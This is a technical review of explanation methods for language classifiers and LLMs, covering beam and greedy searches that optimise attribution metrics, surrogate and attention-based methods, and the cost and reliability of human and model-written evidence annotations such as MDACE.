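It is hard to confirm that a longer explanation is the smallest possible. Suppose a fast method highlights ten tokens in a 132-token review. One run confirms that those ten are enough. Confirming that no set of nine would be enough means ruling out about 25 trillion sets, which would take 800 years of runs unless someone finds a shortcut for that particular model. Reference annotations do not remove this difficulty. The words that people marked are a good candidate set, and one run shows whether the model reaches the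 same output from them alone, but the annotators could not know whether the model could manage with fewer.

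## How well do practical search methods work, and what do they cost?

An exact search takes too long for most texts, so practical methods test only some of the subsets. On short texts, where researchers can check the result, a good search finds the best explanation or comes very close. Nobody can check results on long texts this way. The computation needed for a search also grows quickly with text length, which makes methods that estimate scores from a few hundred random removals more attractive.

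### Greedy search and beam search

A greedy search for the best ordering removes the token that lowers the output most, then the token that lowers it most with the first one gone, and so on. It never revisits a choice. Beam search keeps several partial orderings at once:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend each ordering in the beam with every token it doesn't yet contain, and run the model on the text without those tokens.
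3. Score each new ordering by adding up the falls in output at all its steps so far.
4. Keep the $B$ orderings with the highest sums and return to step 2, until every token has a place.

With $B = 1$, this is greedy search. The procedure suits AOPC because AOPC is an average over steps, so an unfinished ordering already has part of its score. Keeping the lowest sums instead gives an estimate of the lowest AOPC.

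The usual measure of cost is the number of forward passes, which are single runs of the model on one input. The search tries $d$ tokens at the first step, then $d-1$ for each ordering in the beam, and so on, so the total is at most

$$B\,\bigl(d + (d-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \frac{B\,d(d+1)}{2} \approx \frac{B d^2}{2}$$

A beam search with a beam width of 5 needs about 6,900 forward passes for 52 tokens, which takes seven seconds at 1,000 passes per second. For 2,000 tokens, even a greedy search needs about 2 million passes, which would take 33 minutes at the same speed. A large language model reading a long prompt is much slower. At ten passes per second, the search would take more than two days.

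The "either" model from *Normalized AOPC* shows how greedy search can fail (the symbol $\lor$ means "or"):

$$f(x) = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

Removing any single input changes nothing, so all four tie at the first step. If greedy search removes $x_3$ first, the largest fall it can get next is 0.3, from removing $x_4$. The total falls after each step are then 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.4. Starting with $x_1$ gives 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.6, which is the best possible. A greedy search that breaks the tie at random therefore misses the best order half the time.

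A beam of four keeps all four starting points. Of the twelve possible extensions at the second step, the two orderings of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the highest sum, 0.7, and the search ends at 0.6. A beam of three would also always succeed here, because any three of the inputs include $x_1$ or $x_2$.

Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, but a small difference can make greedy search choose the wrong word every time. In the earlier review, "Superb cast, superb script, nice score", greedy search always removes "nice" first and ends with an AOPC of 0.217 instead of 0.263. Beam search with a width of two also keeps the option of removing one "superb" first, so it finds the best ordering.

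Zhou and Shah's algorithm and Edin and colleagues' algorithm both waste part of the beam on different orderings of the same tokens. Removing $x_1$ then $x_2$ leaves the same input as removing $x_2$ then $x_1$, so the rest of the search is identical, and keeping the ordering with the higher sum would be enough. Six tokens have 720 orderings, so a single set of six could fill most of a beam of 1,000. Keeping only the best ordering of each set, as dynamic programming does, would let the same beam cover more sets.

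### How wide the beam has to be

To normalise AOPC, Edin and colleagues run the beam search once for each limit, which takes about $Bd^2$ forward passes in total. On texts of up to 12 words, they found that a beam of 5 ranked models and attribution methods almost identically to exhaustive search. This is encouraging, but short texts have fewer possible orderings, so a narrow beam misses fewer of them.

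For longer texts, they double the beam until the limits barely change twice in a row. A wider beam could still find a combination that all the narrower ones missed, so stable limits are good evidence but not proof. A beam of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets, but AG-News, a set of news items to sort by topic, needed 1,000. Text length can't explain why AG-News needed a wider beam than Yelp, because its texts were shorter, with a median of 37 words compared with 52 for the Yelp reviews.

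Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG-News affect the output only when several of them are removed together, though they did not test this. The idea is plausible. Suppose a 37-word text has three words whose removal changes the output only once all three are gone. All orderings then tie until the last of the three is removed. To find the best ordering, the search must keep a partial ordering that starts with two of these words after its second step. If it breaks ties at random, a beam of 5 has about a 2% chance of keeping one, while a beam of 1,000 almost certainly will.

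The wider beam requires a lot of computation. With a beam of 1,000, the two searches take about 1.4 million forward passes for a 37-word text. A 512-token text with a beam of 5 requires roughly the same number, which took around ten minutes on an A100 graphics processor. That test used BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and many current language models are hundreds of times larger.

### Searching for the best score

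Zhou and Shah use beam search as an explanation method in its own right. They reason that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. Their search maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They tested it on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
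|---|---|---|
| Beam search, $B = 100$ | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| Greedy search | 0.717 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ordering | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Beam search with a width of 100 took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME's 4.75, and greedy search took 0.38. Greedy search therefore achieved most of the improvement over LIME in less than a tenth of LIME's running time. Widening the beam beyond ten improved the results very little.

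That suggests the beam search came close to the best possible score. Zhou and Shah did not check, but the dynamic programming described earlier could confirm or rule this out at this length, because it also works for the combined score.

The search returns only a ranking. Zhou and Shah shift the ranks so that their signs agree as far as possible with those from occlusion, but a user still can't tell whether the top word matters slightly more than the next one or ten times as much.

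### Does optimising a metric spoil it?

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. A search could exploit the details of the formula, or find words that have a drastic effect in one odd fragment of the text and almost none elsewhere. LIME and SHAP are less exposed to the second problem because they average over many fragments.

Zhou and Shah checked for both problems in several ways. The beam search remained competitive on other measures based on removing words. It changed the predicted class after removing 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME, but LIME's scores agreed better with the effects of removing words one at a time. A random ordering did best on another measure, which scores how steadily the output rises as words are added from least to most important. Zhou and Shah attribute this result to a flaw in the measure.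 A correct ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so adding them first should lower the output before it rises.

They also added random noise to the rankings, which should have made the search's scores drop sharply if it had relied on odd fragments. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods, but it still had the best comprehensiveness at the highest noise level. When they compared each method's word scores with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, the beam search came second to LIME.

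The most informative test used planted evidence. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, then added a word such as "excellent", added a short sentence, or replaced common words such as articles and pronouns according to the label. Some versions altered both classes and others only one. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top:

| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient length |
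|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The beam search did best when only one class had an added sentence. Removing that sentence makes the text look like the other class, so the output changes sharply. When both classes have an added sentence, removing it leaves a text that looks like neither, and the search loses its advantage.

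Zhou and Shah conclude that their results largely dispel the concern about Goodhart's law. The results show little sign of harm, but they also give little reason to think that a higher comprehensiveness score means a better explanation. The other removal measures are closely related to the one the search optimised, so doing well on them is weak evidence. The planted test is stronger because the explanation method has no access to its reference and so can't optimise for it directly. On that test, the search did better than LIME once, tied three times and did worse twice.

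Zhou and Shah themselves point out that a winning score proves little. Anyone can make an attribution method come first by defining the metric as distance from that method's output. They recommend testing whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation.

### Searching for a set of fixed size

Many users need a short list of words rather than a complete ordering. Parallel Local Search, introduced by Hase and colleagues, looks for the best set of tokens of a given size. It starts ten runs from random sets. At each step, a run swaps one token in its set for one outside it, skips any set already tested, and keeps the new set only if the score improves. With 1,000 forward passes per explanation, each run can test 100 sets.

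Hase and colleagues gave the other methods the same budget. One comparison was random search, which tests 1,000 random sets and keeps the best. They averaged comprehensiveness over four set sizes, from 5% to 50% of the text:

| Dataset | Average document length | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (shortest sentences) | 11 | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| SNLI | 24 | 0.822 | 0.874 | 0.880 |
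| BoolQ | 120 | 0.520 | 0.558 | 0.728 |
| FEVER | 279 | 0.339 | 0.325 | 0.377 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.400 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | 0.476 | 0.428 | 0.563 |

On the shortest sentences, exhaustive search also scored 0.563, so almost no further improvement was possible. Random search did nearly as well there, because 1,000 tries cover much of the search space for a short text. The swaps made more difference on longer texts.

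Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across the five longer datasets. It has no model of which words matter, but it tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score, so a good sufficiency score can come from the number of attempts alone.

Some of the scores are also suspiciously good. On Evidence Inference, Parallel Local Search had an average sufficiency of −0.208, so the models were on average more confident with a few selected words than with the whole article. This can be legitimate, because leaving out evidence against a conclusion should raise confidence in it. But omitting that evidence improves the score even though a user who sees only the selected words would not learn that the article contained it.

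The advantage also depends on the number of passes available. LIME can compute one set of scores and use it for all four set sizes, while a search must start again for each size. When Hase and colleagues split the 1,000 passes between the four sizes, Parallel Local Search fell to 0.258 on FEVER, below both LIME and random search. Each run could then test only 25 sets, which is probably too few to improve a large random set one swap at a time. They suggest LIME when computing power is limited, several set sizes are needed, and comprehensiveness is the goal. With the full 1,000 passes, Parallel Local Search took about 36 seconds per explanation on the longest articles, twice as long as LIME.

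A deeper objection, which Hase and colleagues attribute to De Cao and colleagues, is that a model can use a word that it doesn't need to reach its answer. For example, a model might decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s by counting both. A search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" can return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault lies with the objective, not with the search, and that one could search for the digits the model used if someone defined "used" precisely. That is a fair defence of search, but without such a definition, a small sufficient set shows only what would have been enough for the answer, not how the model reached it.

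### Using gradients to guide the search

For a large language model, even 1,000 forward passes can be too many. XPrompt, which Chang and colleagues later renamed JoPA, uses a single gradient calculation to guide its search. It first removes the $k$ prompt tokens with the largest gradients. Then, at each step, it draws one removed token and one remaining token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swaps them if that makes the model's original response less probable.

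Chang and colleagues removed three tokens chosen by each method from each prompt and measured the probability of the original response as a fraction of its value with the full prompt. A lower fraction means the removed tokens mattered more. On a headline-writing task with Llama 2, the fraction was 0.604 for XPrompt, 0.817 for integrated gradients and 0.910 for Captum's method of removing one token at a time. The differences were smaller in other tests, such as mental-health questions with the Vicuna model, where the fraction was 0.783 for XPrompt and 0.811 for Captum. XPrompt has an advantage on this measure because it optimises the probability directly. But Llama 2's responses to the shortened prompts also shared less wording with the originals, which XPrompt did not optimise for.

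The gradients help only slightly. After 50 steps, the average log-probability of the original response was −69.4 with the full method, −66.4 when the search started from random tokens, and −67.5 when it chose swaps at random. The average was −42.4 after the first step, and most of the fall from there came from testing swaps.

XPrompt took about 15 seconds per prompt, against 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for Captum, but the comparison is misleading. Scoring a fixed response with each token removed in turn takes one forward pass per token, about as much work as one XPrompt step, and most of these prompts had at most a few hundred tokens. Captum was therefore probably slow because of how the software generated and scored the responses. Chang and colleagues did not test greedy search, which would be a fairer comparison and needs 297 passes to choose three tokens from a 100-token prompt.

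Grouping tokens into larger units is a simpler way to save time. The greedy search in *Where Not to Learn* ranks image regions instead of pixels, and Zhou and Shah provide software that can rank whole sentences. If a 2,000-token prompt has 100 sentences, a greedy search needs 5,050 forward passes to rank the sentences, compared with about 2 million to rank the tokens, but it can't show which words in a sentence mattered.

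Greedy selection also has a guarantee when it adds regions to a blank image, provided that no addition lowers the score and each region adds less as the set grows. Under these conditions, a standard result in optimisation guarantees at least 63% of the best possible improvement for a set of that size. The "either" model meets the conditions when the search adds inputs, but not when it removes them, because removing the second of two interchangeable inputs has a larger effect than removing the first. Language often breaks the conditions whether the search adds or removes words, as in "not bad".

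### Learning from random removals

Surrogate models, simple models that predict the output of a more complex one, avoid a step-by-step search. LIME's linear regression is one example. ContextCite applies the same idea to language models that answer from a supplied context, such as a set of web pages. Its linear model predicts the probability of the original response when random parts of the context are missing.

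Random removal works well on the "either" model. If each input has a 50% chance of being present, the weights of the best linear fit equal the Shapley values given earlier, which rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ highest. This works because a quarter of the samples lack both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the samples show their joint effect without a targeted search.

Larger groups of interchangeable words need more samples. With six synonyms, on average only one sample in 64 lacks them all. The chance of drawing at least one such sample is 40% with 32 samples and 98% with 256.

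*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values without removing anything from the language model's input. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the preceding words. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to those before that token, and takes a vote among them on what the token should be. It then calculates each context token's Shapley value for the result of the vote. The vote is simple enough to calculate these values exactly in a number of steps proportional to $d^2$.

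The Shapley values are exact for the vote, but not for the language model. The formula also gives a positive score only to copies of the token being explained. If the response contains "2010", the method can find "2010" in the hospital note, which is useful for checking dates, names and doses. But if the response contains "nicotine", the words "former smoker" cannot get a positive score, even if the model relied on them.

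### Paying for the search once

ContextCite has to remove parts of the context again for every new response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method, AT2, that does most of this work in advance. It uses attention weights, which the language model calculates anyway. The model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some track the relevant text much better than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the length of a field goal, one head attended to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the article, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

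AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. With $a_{\ell h}(s)$ for the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to a part $s$ of the input, averaged over the tokens of the response, the score is

$$\phi_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients $\theta$ from 2,000 training examples. For each example, they record the probability of the model's response under 32 random removals, then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict these probabilities. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, a new explanation needs only the attention weights and the coefficients. Even when the software has to recompute the attention weights, an explanation takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

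The next table compares the number of forward passes per explanation, using the formulas and budgets above:

| Method | 52 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 53 | 2,001 |
| Greedy search | 1,378 | 2.0 million |
| Beam search, $B = 5$ | 6,890 | 10.0 million |
| Parallel Local Search, one set size | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear surrogate with 256 removals | 256 | 256 |
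| AT2, after training | under 1 | under 1 |

A fixed compute budget does not guarantee the same quality on a longer text, but one greedy search over 2,000 tokens still uses about 31 times as many forward passes as training AT2. Compared with a surrogate that needs 32 removals per response, AT2 makes up for its training compute after roughly 2,000 explanations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers from two language models, and on the intermediate reasoning of a third. They measured how far the response's probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each response using many removals. It consistently beat a simple average over all heads, which did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions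 worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

Both measures test what AT2 learned to predict, so the objection about optimising a metric still applies. A more independent test used questions that require two relevant passages from a larger collection. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than keeping those selected by a 32-removal surrogate. The scores are therefore useful for finding relevant text, though a passage can be relevant without having influenced the original answer.

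AT2 and Mihaila's ExpNet both use a small trained model to turn attention values into scores. ExpNet learns to predict which words annotators would mark, while AT2 learns to predict how the explained model's own response changes when parts of the input are removed. AT2 needs no reference annotations or outputs, so it is an unsupervised explanation method despite its training stage. However, it needs access to the explained model's attention weights, which commercial providers often withhold, and its coefficients have to be learned again for each model.

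## What does it cost to require references?

A search uses computing time for every explanation, whereas reference annotations take people's time, mostly before anyone explains an output. Specialised texts require expert annotators. Correct outputs are usually easier to obtain, but requiring them limits where a method can run and which outputs a test covers.

### Marking the evidence

*MDACE* documents the labour of annotation unusually well. Two professional coders worked on inpatient billing and two on professional fees, because few people are experienced in both. Over two months they marked 9,499 evidence spans. Of these, 3,936 were in the records of 302 hospital admissions, and 5,563 came from a second pass over 52 of those admissions.

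The same collection of hospital records has 47,719 training documents with billing codes but no marked evidence. The hospital needed the codes to send bills, but billing doesn't require marked evidence, so someone has to produce it specially. The usual split of the inpatient annotations leaves 181 admissions for training, and the test set that Beckh and colleagues used has only 61 discharge summaries with 586 spans.

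*MDACE* calls the work costly but gives neither hours nor prices. If the two inpatient coders worked full time for the whole two months, they spent about 700 hours, or 2.3 hours per admission. At that rate, marking all 47,719 training documents would take about 110,000 hours, or 55 years of work for one person. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the coders may have worked part time and an admission often has more than one document to read. Even so, the work would be far beyond most research budgets. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which presents a coding system built from several language-model agents, describes *MDACE* as still among the very few public sources of marked evidence for long clinical notes.

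A new code system makes many of these annotations out of date, because each one ties a phrase to a particular code. The hospital originally used ICD-9, which has about 14,000 codes. The American version of its successor, ICD-10, has about 69,000 for diagnoses and 82,000 for procedures. Suppose an old code covers pain in any limb, while the new ones distinguish the left leg from the right. The word "left" would now be evidence, but annotators using the old code had no reason to mark it.

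The *MDACE* coders therefore worked in ICD-10, and software translated their codes back to ICD-9. Translating in that direction mostly means dropping detail rather than guessing it, but 17.5% of the inpatient annotations have only an approximate match in ICD-9, and another 6.2% have several possible ones. The inpatient annotations also cover 1,024 different ICD-10 codes, less than 1% of the total, so most codes have no marked example in either system.

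### Incomplete and disputed marks

Coders normally stop once they have enough evidence to justify a code. *MDACE* asked the inpatient team to work this way and the professional-fee team to mark all the evidence. Beckh and colleagues report roughly three times more evidence when coders mark everything, but the averages they cite, 31.4 and 11.3, are counts of codes per admission. The span counts in *MDACE* differ about eightfold, with 107 spans per admission from the professional-fee team and 13 from the inpatient team. The professional-fee team assigned nearly three times as many codes and marked about three times as many spans for each. Some of the difference is due to billing rules rather than thoroughness.

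Marking all the evidence also takes longer, so that team finished only 52 admissions. *MDACE* warns that even these annotations may contain most but not all of the evidence.

Beckh and colleagues compared the sufficient and complete evidence in the 118 notes that both teams had annotated. The teams had 331 codes in common, but the sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence, as one would expect, for only 55 of them. That number may exaggerate the conflict. Beckh and colleagues say they tested for a strict subset, which could exclude cases where both teams marked exactly the same words, and a single extra word, such as "pleural" before "effusions", might also fail the test. But the comparison left out the larger disagreement, the 1,602 codes in those notes that the teams did not share.

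The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Suppose two people each mark 10 words in a 100-word text and have 5 of them in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 words, counting the unmarked ones, but alpha is only 0.45. An explanation that copied one of them exactly would have an F1 of 0.50 against the other. Low agreement therefore limits what an overlap score can mean, since a method that scores 0.50 on this text may already be as good as a person.

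To measure agreement in *MDACE*, both coders in each team marked the same three admissions independently. Alpha was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the professional-fee team. The coders then discussed their differences, a supervisor settled the rest, and alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* quotes only the later figures as evidence of quality, but these don't measure how closely two coders agree when they work independently.

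*MDACE* attributes the low initial agreement to optional codes, one coder's inexperience, and coders marking the same fact in different places. It argues that the last of these should count as agreement. That is fair for a clerk, but ordinary overlap scores do not count it that way.

Mihaila reports alphas of 0.84 for film reviews, 0.64 for grammaticality and 0.46 for hate speech in the data used to test ExpNet, his trained explainer. The order is plausible. People can easily point to "terrible" in a bad review, whereas an ungrammatical sentence often has several words that could be the error.

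The agreement figures are less solid. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the review and grammaticality test sets, but according to the appendix, they verified markings that a language model had already made on 195 reviews and 51 sentences. Starting from the same markings would tend to make them agree more than if they had annotated from scratch. The 0.46 comes from the original hate-speech dataset, and Mihaila does not specify whether it measures agreement on the marked words or on whether a post was hateful.

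### Explaining the correct answer or the model's own

Reference outputs can also be disputed. The inpatient coders who reviewed the 302 admissions confirmed only 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 original codes. Missing surgical notes account for about a third of the unconfirmed codes, and *MDACE* suggests that changes in coding guidelines may explain others. So even in a large dataset, which codes count as correct depends on who assigned them and when.

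How an attribution uses a reference output matters more than where the output came from. A language model reads "We landed in Sydney and drove to Australia's capital," and has to continue. The correct next word is "Canberra", but the model prefers "Sydney". These are invented probabilities, with occlusion scores calculated from them:

| Word removed | Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Score towards "Sydney" | Score towards "Canberra" |
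|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.30 | | |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| capital | 0.65 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.28 |

When the model answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", an attribution for its own answer highlights "Sydney" in the input, which suggests that the model repeated a city it had just read. An attribution for the correct answer highlights "capital" and gives "Sydney" a large negative score. Both describe the model accurately, but the scores for "Canberra" are useful to a developer who wants to know what stood in the way of the right answer. They would mislead a user if presented as the explanation of the model's output, because "capital" played almost no part in producing it.

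The distinction nearly disappears when there are only two possible answers. Their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and their occlusion scores differ only in sign. That may be why studies of sentiment classifiers rarely discuss the distinction at length. This symmetry doesn't hold for a model that chooses among thousands of codes or tokens.

In attribution software, the choice of which output to explain can be a single setting, such as the "target" option in Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) defines the goal as explaining the predicted label, not the true one. Its method repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the prompt with substitutes from another language model, then adjusts each token's score according to how far the probability of the explained word fell. This doesn't require knowing whether that word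 was right.

Some studies have a good reason to explain the reference rather than the model's prediction. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, used attributions to predict the brain activity of people listening to recorded stories. They explained the word that came next in the story, whatever the model had predicted, because that was the word the listeners heard. Obtaining the reference took no extra work, since it was already in the story.

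A new hospital record doesn't come with the correct codes. The clerk has the model's suggested codes, which nobody would need if the correct ones were already known. A method that requires the correct answer therefore can't be used where people most want explanations, except later, in an audit.

The same gap affects tests that include codes the model missed, because nobody knows which codes those are when the model is in use. A hospital could request an explanation for every code the model gives even a small probability. This requires no reference, but the clerk would have to read evidence for many codes that don't belong in the record.

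### Keeping only the correct predictions

Evaluations often use reference outputs to filter their data. Mihaila trains and tests ExpNet only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly. He excludes the other texts from training because, he argues, attention patterns may be unreliable when the model is wrong, and from testing because he wants to explain "true decision-making rather than error patterns".

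That justification for the test is weak, because a wrong prediction is as much the model's decision as a right one. A better reason to discard wrong predictions is that annotators mark evidence only for the correct label, so an overlap score would penalise an attribution for identifying what caused a mistake. Removal tests don't have this problem, so a study that uses them has little reason to discard wrong predictions.

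The filter removes the cases in which a user needs to notice a mistake. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 texts, a filtered test covers only those 900. It can't show whether the explanations for the other 100 would alert a reader to the mistake or make it more convincing. Such a test would never detect that Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Mihaila notes that ExpNet can produce an explanation for any prediction, but his results don't show how good its explanations of errors are.

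Filtering also complicates comparisons between models. It leaves 700 of those texts for a classifier with 70% accuracy and 950 for one with 95% accuracy, and the 700 are likely to be easier on average. Some of the difference between the two classifiers' scores would then come from the difference in texts.

Zhao and Shan use a filter that needs no correct answers. One of their datasets has prompts with an irrelevant sentence inserted, such as an aside about a dream in a text about landing in Japan. They keep a prompt only if the model predicts the same next word with and without that sentence. This leaves between 37 and 149 prompts, depending on the model, so it shares the problem of testing different models on different texts. But anyone could apply the filter to new inputs, because it only requires stable predictions.

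### References written by language models

Language models can mark evidence much faster than professional coders. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built a test set of 2,000 items in this way. HETA itself is an unsupervised method for language models. It scores token $i$ as

$$\phi_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ measures how much attention flows from the token to the position of the answer. $S_i$ measures how sharply the answer's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is near zero. $I_i$ is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

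Each test item combines a story passage with a passage from a science question set and ends with the science question. In one example, the story is about a woman returning to her village after a storm, the science passage explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is which part of the plant it occurs in. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the tokens in the science passage necessary for the correct answer, and Pramanik and colleagues kept only the tokens that both marked. The two sets of marks agreed with an F1 of 0.91.

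Agreement this high shows that the instruction was clear and the labels are consistent, but not that the labels are correct. Suppose ten tokens are necessary, and each model marks all ten plus two wrong ones. If the wrong ones differ, the F1 between the models is 0.83, and keeping only the shared marks removes every error. If both models mark the same two wrong tokens, the F1 is 1.00 and both errors stay in the reference. Two models trained on much the same text and given the same instruction could easily share mistakes. The task was also easy, because the science passage always contains the answer word for word and the models were told to look only there.

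The two annotating models marked words without any information about the models under test. Many language models could answer that photosynthesis happens in leaves without using the passage, and a faithful attribution then need not give the marked words higher scores. The marks also show evidence for the correct answer, while HETA explains the first token of the tested model's generated answer, so the two concern the same answer only when that model is right.

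Pramanik and colleagues score each method by the attribution on the marked tokens minus the attribution on the story:

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in \text{marked}} \phi_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{story}} \phi_j$$

They first normalise the scores so that the total over both passages is 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result can't exceed 1. But the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, which contradicts the definition, so HETA's lead on this test deserves little weight until somebody explains the scale. The results table also calls the marks human-annotated, although no people annotated them.

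Comparing a model's marks with human marks is more informative than comparing them with another model's, and a small comparison is affordable. Before having Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotate his training texts, Mihaila checked several models against human marks. On film reviews, the best of seven prompts found 77% of the tokens that people had marked, but only 58% of the tokens it marked were also marked by people. On ungrammatical sentences, the figures were 92% and 85%. These figures are somewhat inflated because he chose the prompts by their results, but they show how much the quality of model-written marks can vary with the task. Model-written marks also cost money, which is why Mihaila stopped at about 6,000 film reviews.

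Language models can therefore extend a set of human annotations cheaply if people have checked a sample, but the added annotations are no better than the human ones as evidence about the model being explained.

### Paying per dataset or per explanation

Annotating a dataset takes a lot of work, but it only has to be done once. A model trained on the annotations can then produce explanations with almost no extra work. A search needs no such initial work, but it has to run again for every explanation.

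If coding costs \$40 an hour, 700 hours would cost \$28,000. A greedy search over a 2,000-token record takes about 33 minutes at 1,000 forward passes per second, which would cost \$1.10 if the processor costs \$2 an hour. The annotation would therefore cost as much as about 25,000 searches. Every code needs its own search to explain it, and the inpatient coders assigned an average of 11.3 codes per admission, so a hospital would reach 25,000 searches after about 2,200 admissions.

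Cheaper unsupervised methods reverse the result. Pramanik and colleagues report that the full version of HETA took 1,230 seconds to explain 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. At the same assumed price, \$28,000 would pay for about 41 million explanations. Cost is therefore a reason to avoid token-by-token searches on long texts, but it's hardly a reason to prefer annotation over unsupervised methods in general.

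Annotations remain useful when the model changes. Those in *MDACE* describe the records rather than a particular model, so researchers can use them to train or test each new coding system, whereas a search result for one model may not hold for the next. But annotations stop being useful when the task changes. If a hospital adopts a new code system, an unsupervised method can explain a model's suggestions as soon as that model exists, while annotated evidence for the new codes isn't available until coders mark it.

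## What does training on reference annotations add?

Researchers can train on marked evidence in two ways. They can penalise the model when its attention falls outside the marked words, or they can leave the model unchanged and train a small separate network to predict which words people would mark. Both approaches usually make explanations agree better with human marks. It is much less clear whether they also make explanations more faithful, partly because few of the studies measured faithfulness.

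### A penalty on attention

Along with its annotations, *MDACE* introduced the training method that Edin and colleagues later adopted for their supervised model. The coding model has a separate set of attention weights for every code. It uses them to average the vectors that encode the text, then computes the code's probability from that average. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{codes}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(r \,\|\, a), \qquad \text{KL}(r \,\|\, a) = \sum_{i \in G} r_i \log\frac{r_i}{a_i}$$

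$L_{\text{codes}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong codes, $a_i$ is the attention on token $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the marks count. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence written here in its usual form, measures how far the attention is from $r$, which divides a total of 1 equally among the marked tokens $G$.

In the earlier note, "Former smoker, lives alone, walks daily, quit smoking in 2010", the annotators marked four words. Attention of 0.25 on each gives a divergence of zero. Attention of 0.1 on each, with the remaining 0.6 on "2010", gives $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. Spreading that 0.6 over all six unmarked words also gives 0.92, because the formula counts only the attention on marked words.

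If the annotators had marked only "Former smoker", attention of 0.25 on each of the four words would give a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Training would then reduce the model's attention to "quit smoking", even though it is good evidence. This is a risk with *MDACE*, because its inpatient coders marked only enough evidence to justify each code.

The penalty changes the model's computation, since attention determines how much each vector contributes to the average. But it doesn't control what those vectors contain. The encoder mixes information between positions before the attention layer, so a model that relies on the year could store the year in the vectors at the marked words and attend only to those. The penalty would be low and the heat map would look right, but the model would still depend on "2010". The training could also encourage the encoder to keep information about each word at that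 word's position, which would be more useful.

### Attention changes more than the model does

On the *MDACE* test records, training on annotations from 181 admissions raised the token F1 of attention from 0.362 to 0.430. Recall rose from 0.332 to 0.463, while precision barely changed. The trained model was still poor at highlighting whole phrases. In a sample of 50 outputs, it matched 30 of 33 single-token spans exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones, often highlighting just "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease".

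Training on the marks did not make the predicted codes more accurate. F1 on the development records was 0.583 without the marks and 0.581 with them. *MDACE* attributes this to the small number of marked records compared with the 47,719 ordinary training documents. That is reasonable, but the result would be the same if the training had shifted the model's attention without much changing how it assigns codes.

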